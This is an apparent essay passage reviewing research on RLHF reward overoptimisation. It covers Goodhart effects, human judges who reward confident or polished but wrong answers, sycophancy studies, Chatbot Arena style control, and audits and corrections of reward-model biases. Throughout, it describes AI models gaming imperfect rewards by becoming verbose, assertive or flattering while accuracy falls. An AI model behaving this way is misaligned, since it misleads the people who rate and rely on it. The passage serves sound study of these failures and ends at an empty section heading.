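Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. If the variances are equal, quality keeps rising by half a point for each point of score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and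 the policy will write past the point where length helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which a policy could exploit in the same way.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the question of form and substance, which is that their setup leaves out labelers who choose answers that only *appear* to match what they want. It measures the gap between the training reward and the judgements behind it, and treats those judgements as the truth. In the worked example, that gap would be zero if the reward model predicted raters perfectly. Their approval would still rise throughout training while accuracy fell to 33%, so a developer waiting for approval to fall would have no signal to stop training.

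### What later experiments have added

One might hope to avoid overoptimisation by doing without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around, so that a policy's own probabilities imply a reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the Z term, so developers can train the policy directly on people's choices. This method, direct preference optimisation, aims at the same optimum, so the worked example applies to it unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods of this kind, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one rewarded surface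 feature isn't enough to prevent it.

Other recent experiments use rewards that don't come from a standard preference model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, rewarding it for meeting the items on a rubric. The training score kept rising to 72%, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the contrast between form and substance more directly. It trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 new examples before and after. After training, the model used more citations and more legalese, and its answers were 86 words longer on average. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. This is a dramatic case of the pattern in the table's last row, but it covers only one task and one proxy, and it can't show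 how often human ratings lead to similar results.

More preference data should at least make the reward model a better predictor of its judges. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this helps. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Drifting further than the data support brings no benefit, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. The returns are meagre. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Tests with human preferences remain for future work.

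Developers can also collect fresh feedback during training and retrain the reward model on it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less. Retraining lets people reject strange outputs that the old reward model scored highly, but it does nothing about outputs that fool people too, because people will approve those again in the next round.

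### Where the argument breaks down

An imperfect reward does not have to make a model worse. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that across all possible stochastic policies, only trivial cases meet this condition, such as a constant reward. But their result concerns what could happen under some policy, and training may never find that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a harmless error. If a proxy adds the same constant to every true reward, all its scores are wrong but its ranking is perfect, so choosing by it does no harm. The risk depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer.

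*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes this more precise by treating the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty lets quality grow without limit, provided quality has no ceiling of its own. If very large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies achieve an enormous average score by occasionally producing an answer with an extreme score. These policies barely differ from the starting policy, so they incur little KL penalty, but their true quality is no better.

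The scores of two open reward models mostly looked safe in this respect. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that one of them would overrate, the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and add less than 0.03 to the average score. They doubt, however, that errors are independent of quality in practice. I think independence is the more important condition here. The worked example has no extreme scores, since polish never adds more than 1.0. When polish is unrelated to correctness and correctness adds 0.2, optimising more by lowering β to 0.1 raises accuracy to 92% and brings polished wrong answers back down to 8%. More optimisation lowers accuracy only when polished answers are more likely to be wrong.

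The argument also weakens when evaluators can check the answers. If Lang and colleagues' evaluator sees everything, her choices determine the true values up to a constant, and the policy that looks best is the best one. Partial checking can also be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. In the example where wrong answers start out more polished, accuracy stays at 60% if correctness adds about 0.28 to the reward, far less than the 1.0 that polish adds. If correctness adds only 0.2, accuracy drops to 52%, even though raters still prefer a correct answer to an equally polished wrong one.

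Substance may instead be the easiest route to approval. In the formula, an answer is easy to reach if the starting policy already gives it fairly often. With the last row of the table reversed, so that 35% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones start out polished, rewarding polish alone raises accuracy to 82%. Stiennon and colleagues' final models may be a real example. Labelers rated their summaries higher for accuracy, coverage and coherence than those of models trained only on demonstrations. When a model writes a short summary of a post that the labeler can read, covering what the post contains is probably an easier way to please the labeler than inventing something. But the formula only reweights answers that the model can already give, so it doesn't show whether a network trained step by step will learn a confident tone sooner than it learns tax law.

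Light optimisation limits the damage as well. With β at 1 instead of 0.25, accuracy in the table's last row falls to 52% instead of 33%. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for stopping before the true reward can decline. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but stopping that early lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average. Training for only a few steps may not prevent the damage either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a set of 84 examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, with more than 400 steps remaining.

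## What human judges reward besides correctness

The worked example assumed a reward of 1.0 for polish. Experiments on people are needed to test whether real judges reward polish, and if so, whether they do it because polish misleads them or because they reasonably like well-presented answers.

### Tone changes how many errors people report

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what an overall score measures. They recruited two groups of native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. One group rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. The other group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations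 of the source material lowered it much less.

The second experiment shows why asking people to mark factual errors, rather than give overall impressions, may not be enough to solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues instructed five models to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected 1,500 texts. Annotators marked errors without seeing these instructions, and their guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated about 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

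| Hidden instruction | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported errors in about three times as many cautious texts as assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in half as many cautious texts as assertive ones. A developer who relied on the crowd would have concluded that the assertive style was more accurate. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowd's judgements of fact.

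An assertive tone undermines error annotation as well as preference scores. Someone may prefer an assertive text because she enjoys reading it, but an annotator looking for factual errors is supposed to judge only substance. If tone changes her answer, a separate "factuality" label contains some of the same bias as the overall score. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect when they showed annotators texts next to the wrong prompts. Annotators marked the texts as less factual, even though the mismatch made them irrelevant but no less true.

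In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than being too short or ungrammatical did. Scoring several qualities separately made the language models better judges, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements.

The researchers had about 60 texts for each instruction, so each rate in the table is based on at most fifteen or so erroneous texts. The instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the errors in assertive texts may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to confidence. A better-controlled test would present the same claim in both tones.

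Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests that training on such scores could make models more assertive. Llama 2, the only model compared that had gone through full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at a given level of quality. But it differed from them in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

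### The same answer with a longer explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, come closer to the cleaner test. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Different people saw the same answer with different explanations, which varied in length and stated confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest replies, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

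People trusted an answer more when the model sounded more confident and when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for long explanations over short ones was 25, meaning that the data are 25 times as likely if length matters as if it doesn't. For short explanations over none, the factor exceeded 100, which indicates stronger evidence but not necessarily a larger effect.

Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, and did not seem to help readers tell them apart. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by taking a correct answer and a wrong one at random and measuring how often readers had more confidence in the correct one. Guessing would give 50%. Readers managed 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies, and the Bayes factor gave moderate evidence that there was no difference between the two.

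These readers mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. When they overrode the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A physicist reading about two colliding carts might gain more from a long explanation, because she could notice its mistakes.

It is reasonable for readers to be swayed by a confident tone as long as tone varies with the chance of being right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, at about 75% to 78% on the same measure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If training rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, tone stops being useful evidence, but readers still respond to it.

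### Programmers who could run the code

Readers who can test an answer should depend less on how it sounds. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave 12 programmers, mostly students, questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each question came with a human answer from the site and an answer from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Both answers had the same fonts and code formatting. Participants had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each. They could search the web and run the code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

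The 12 participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for the AI answers. But they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said they had believed a wrong answer because its explanation was logical, comprehensive and readable. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Familiarity with the topic had no significant relation to missed errors, but the sample could easily have been too small to show one.

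When participants did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions Kabir and colleagues chose incorrectly, so people who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer in roughly 63% of such cases. The sample is too small to make much of the difference, but the data give no sign that ChatGPT's correct answers won more often than its incorrect ones.

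The study also can't isolate the effect of style, since the two answers to each question differed in content. In a wider comparison of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers used more words associated with confidence and fewer associated with risk. Some participants liked its polite, textbook manner, while others preferred the casual tone of the human answers. GPT-3.5's error rate is out of date, but people may still find it hard to spot a mistake in a better model's clear explanation, even when they have the means to check it.

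### Answers that agree with the user

Besides polish, agreement can appeal to judges. Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these labels correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

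Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a response winning, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. None of these effects was large, and a single feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points.

Agreeing with users isn't always sycophantic, because they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyses three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. How strongly human preferences reward agreement depends on the topic, the validity of the user's claim and the way annotators work, so the claim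 that these preferences teach flattery is too broad.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agreeing with the user was always or nearly always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy ones, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum, to harder ones, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. They admit that a few of the statements may be true. For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph correcting the user and another agreeing with him. To make the second as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then chose between the two paragraphs without looking anything up.

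The crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This is limited evidence about flattery, because the workers were judging responses to other people's mistaken beliefs and had no views of their own to protect. The experiment measures how well people resist a persuasive falsehood when they can't check it. That is still a realistic problem for RLHF, in which paid annotators often judge answers to other people's questions.

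*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how people respond when a model takes their side. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed the narrator's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds of conversation discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

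In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, it left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that affirmation itself raises ratings. It is less clear that the ratings were mistaken. The Reddit verdicts provide a rough standard for who was right in the first experiment, but nobody independently judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. An overall rating of advice can also reflect how supportive it felt, and support is part of what people want when they talk about a quarrel. The effects on conviction and willingness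 to apologise are more worrying than the higher ratings, because a developer who collects only ratings would not see those effects.

### How leaderboards estimate the effect of style

Crowd judgements also rank released models against each other. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each score to a model instead of a single answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms for style:

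P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and each γ is the estimated effect of one of those differences. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' combined total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500, and then normalises the result. Fitting the βs and γs together estimates each model's strength against a rival whose answers have the same length and formatting.

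Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the formatting features exceeded 0.031. If the normalised units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer with a length advantage of one unit would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is a modest advantage, but many models had similar scores, so removing it changed the rankings considerably. These were some of the changes in August 2024:

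| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The regression can't guarantee that the new ranks measure substance with the style removed. Since every model has its own β, the length coefficient mostly reflects whether a model does better against the same rival when its answer is longer than usual. Those longer answers may also contain more substance. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If length partly reflects quality in this way, the correction penalises models for being thorough.

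When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, lists had a coefficient of 0.111. When it also controlled for length, the coefficient fell to 0.031, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. The length coefficient might shrink in the same way if the regression included correctness, but the voting data doesn't include which answers were correct.

In a later analysis, Arena, which runs the leaderboard, also controlled for emoji counts and tone, using a language model to classify tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat them, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them. Those users got what they wanted, but a correction for tone would count the insults as style.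 Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for loading time is easier to justify, because a slow connection has nothing to do with an answer's content.

### When a preference for form is a bias

According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, style is bound up with information and shouldn't be treated as a distraction, and if RLHF makes a model more fun to use, that has value too. Judges who reward form are sometimes rewarding real quality. A numbered list helps someone assembling a shelf, and a longer explanation can be better because it includes a step that a shorter one leaves out.

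Whether a preference is a bias depends partly on what the judge is trying to assess. A reader can reasonably like a text better because it has headings, but one who thinks it contains fewer factual errors for that reason is probably mistaken, since headings don't make claims true. Steyvers and colleagues' length result is therefore better evidence of bias than a leaderboard coefficient. Their readers were estimating correctness, and longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

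An experiment can separate the effects of polish and correctness more fully by varying each independently. For each question, researchers would write four answers: correct and polished, correct and plain, wrong and polished, and wrong and plain. Both wrong answers would contain the same planted error. Preferring the polished correct answer to the plain correct one may be legitimate. But if people who want a correct answer choose the polished wrong one over the plain correct one, the polish has led them to the wrong choice. Repeating the experiment with answers from before and after RLHF would also show whether training had made wrong answers more convincing.

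The researchers could then vary how well judges can check the answers. If judges stop preferring the polished wrong answer once they have more time, reference works or relevant training, they had been misled. If they still prefer headings after finding every error, they probably just like headings. Kabir and colleagues let all their participants run code, and Sharma and colleagues let none of theirs look anything up, but the tasks differed too much for comparing the two studies to isolate the effect of checking. Hosking and colleagues came closer to isolating it, because they compared crowd workers with researchers who judged some of the same texts.

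Advice about personal conflicts may have no correct answer to check ratings against. Researchers could still ask people to rate the advice again after hearing the other person's account, or a month later, when they know what came of following it. People who still value the supportive reply may have wanted support all along, but if they change their minds, their first rating was a poor guide to what they wanted.

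A legitimate preference for form can still reduce accuracy in training, because the reward model is trained on which answer the judge chose, without the reason for the choice. When wrong answers start out more polished, as in the worked example, whether accuracy falls depends on how much correctness adds to the reward relative to polish. Researchers could estimate that ratio for real judges from their choices among the four kinds of answer, and measure how far it falls when errors are hard to find.

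## What reward models have learned to score highly

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to reward clear layout, which is sensible, but also to reward confident prose even when the confidence is unwarranted. Researchers can find out which features it rewards by comparing the scores it gives different answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly explains that plants stop producing chlorophyll, which leaves other pigments visible. The other is longer, puts phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the invented explanation slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

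That is clearly an error, but the answers differ in length, layout and truth, so we can't tell from the scores which difference caused it. The gap is also tiny. With β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by only about 1.17. To show that a reward model is biased, we need many pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

### Changing one feature at a time

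In a counterfactual audit, researchers change one feature of an answer while keeping the content, then check whether the reward model and people prefer the same version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features common in AI-written text: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

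For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one, then rewrite the answer with more of the feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, they had GPT-4o rewrite that version again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The researchers then scored the pairs with four open reward models.

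The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred structure about as often, and the models' rankings differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. The result for length is better evidence of a bias, because the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%.

Reward models and people disagreed most often about vagueness and jargon, in more than 50% of pairs. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. If the reward models' choices had been unrelated to people's, these two jargon rates would have led to disagreement in about 49% of pairs, so the scores gave almost no information about which version people would prefer on jargon.

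Across all five features, the average disagreement was 39.4%. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models of the kind developers often use as judges in place of people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

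Some of the disagreement comes from the human judges. Judging by their agreement rates, all three agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, so another panel might have reversed many of those verdicts. The judges were unanimous on 56 of 98 vagueness pairs, but for those technical questions the judges were three of the researchers. The rewrites also sometimes change the content. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains mentions of 30 minutes of daily activity and cortisol, and a reader could reasonably want both.

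### Tracing the preferences to the training data

All four reward models had learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may come with real expertise. That could explain why annotators slightly favoured it there, while the audit's judges mostly rejected it when GPT-4o had added it to an otherwise similar answer. A reward model that accurately predicted the annotators' choices could therefore still overrate jargon.

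This explanation works less well for vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the audit, yet the reward models favoured vagueness much more than people did.

A preference for length can also be hard to trace. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 comparisons. Preferred entries averaged only 16 characters more than rejected ones (956 versus 940). But each entry includes the earlier conversation, and if the averages count that text, 16 characters is a larger share of the final answer than it seems. The averages could also hide a preference for longer answers on some prompts and shorter answers on others. Adding each answer's length as an input raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 72% to 75%.

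The OpenAssistant project trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and other datasets, but the model still strongly favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.61 between the model's scores and answer length on a standard benchmark. If the model learned little about length from HH-RLHF, the preference must have come from the other datasets, the underlying language model, or some other feature that longer answers tend to have.

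Reward models also fail to reproduce many of the human labels they are trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tested an OpenAssistant reward model on the HH-RLHF pairs used to train it. In 26% of them, the model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. They call this "alignment resistance", but much of it is probably noise. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Among the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the human label in only 34% of those where it found a difference.

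SEAL also contains some evidence that human feedback can shift a reward model from form towards substance. Before training on HH-RLHF, an eloquent answer scored 1.40 points more than a comparable one that wasn't eloquent. After training, the gap was 0.81 points, and the effect of being harmless had risen from −0.85 to 2.09 points. When Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a sample of the answers in a different tone, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell only from 74% to 71%.

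### Length, hedging and agreement in newer reward models

Developers have tried to remove length bias from newer reward models and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark, on school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. OpenAssistant's older model did no better than chance at picking the concise correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, so they scored some short wrong answers above long correct ones.

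All five reward models tended to give lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. The models also tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Training a policy on these scores could teach it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

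To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models picked the suggested wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, since they had picked the right answer without the suggestion.

They also found a subtler preference for the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable an answer was under that model relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations were modest, averaging about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring them suggests that this preference accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for some language models. These figures cover only how closely an answer resembles one model's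 writing, so length or formatting could have larger effects.

### Corrections that also remove quality

The simplest correction for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character. A more flexible one, locally weighted regression, estimates the average score at each length and subtracts that. Shinoda and colleagues tested both on the RM-Bench benchmark, where the better answer is the more stylish one in Easy comparisons and the less stylish one in Hard comparisons. The table shows how often FsfairX picked the better answer.

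| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Editing neurons linked to style | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Without a correction, FsfairX did no better than guessing on the Hard comparisons. A much larger reward model, which led another benchmark, scored 93% on the Easy comparisons but 52% on the Hard ones. Regression raised FsfairX's Hard score by 30 points but lowered its Easy score by almost as much.

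The loss follows from what the regression removes. Suppose an answer's score is its quality q plus a bias b(L) that depends on its length L. The average score at each length is then

E[q | L] + b(L)

and subtracting it leaves

q − E[q | L]

The correction removes the length bias, but it also removes credit for any quality that longer answers tend to have. An answer now scores well only if it is better than other answers of the same length. When someone asks for a full proof or a recipe with every step, short answers are worse on average, and the corrected score does not reflect this. The fixed penalty has a similar problem, because it lowers the score as much for a necessary step as for padding of the same length.

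Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and holds those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity. It mostly avoids trading accuracy on Easy comparisons for accuracy on Hard ones, but partly because it changes so little. On a second reward model, it raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered it on the Easy ones by half a percentage point.

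Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep scoring the original winner higher. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a standard benchmark barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points) were statistically clear. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points, which could be chance. A real rise wouldn't be surprising, though, because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so a reward model can learn to score lists lower even where people like them.

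Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. They compare the reward model's internal states for long and short correct answers, take the average difference as a "length" direction p, and remove that component from every new state h:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The same procedure works for hedging. It reduced both biases while lowering average accuracy on a standard benchmark by less than one point. It failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

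The best correction may depend on the data. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares separate edits to a reward model for features such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it applies the edits for the features that most affect the scores there, without needing to know which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with people's choices, accuracy rose from 33% to 51%, which is still close to guessing.

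### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Features of style tend to occur together, so a correction aimed at one can affect others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning on the scores of a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length:

R = r − λ·(number of tokens)/100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version four times. As λ rose to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused these changes.

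Lamparth and colleagues point out that hedging makes answers longer. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty therefore discourages hedging further. This could explain the small rise in confidence. It doesn't obviously explain the much larger fall in accuracy, which might have happened because the model wrote less before reaching an answer.

The choice of reward model may also make the result look worse than usual. In Fein and colleagues' maths test, this reward model was one of the newer ones that already gave lower scores to long correct answers, so there was little reason to add a length penalty there. A penalty might do less harm with a reward model that overrates length.

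Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the testers know the true value of every answer, because training's outcome also depends on the starting policy.

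The last two rows of the table in the worked example about polish use the same reward, but accuracy falls only in the row where wrong answers start out more polished. A test of the reward alone would give the same result for both rows.

According to a second proof, comparing the policies trained with and without the correction does work. Researchers need to measure the true reward and any other features that the correction might have strengthened. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of this. Even a complete report would cover only the features researchers thought to measure.

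They also retested the regression on length. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the regression. The comparison within prompts is more relevant to RLHF, because training raises or lowers an answer's probability relative to other answers to the same prompt.

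### Whether a policy will exploit the bias

An audit can show that a reward model overrates a feature, but not that a policy trained with that model will exploit the error. Most of the audits above count how often one version of an answer scores higher, whereas training responds to how much higher it scores, relative to β. The policy also has to produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it. GPT-4o wrote the answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, and another model's answers may differ in other ways.

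In one experiment, policies did pick up the bias. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models on a reward model's scores, with and without their edits. With the original scores, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words on average, but with the edited scores they grew only to 285. The other model's answers grew from 301 to 318 words with the original scores and shrank to 291 with the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5, used as the judge, rated the answers after training on the edited scores as less sycophantic and similar or better in quality. But a general quality rating doesn't test accuracy, so it could have missed a loss like the one in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

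In Lamparth and colleagues' runs without a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence was the same after 600 steps as at the start. A developer who had seen only Fein and colleagues' audit would probably have predicted a rise, because the audit found that the same reward model gives hedged answers lower scores. However, the two studies measured confidence in different ways, and longer training or a weaker KL penalty might have raised it.

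## The experiment on misleading evaluators and its disputed replication

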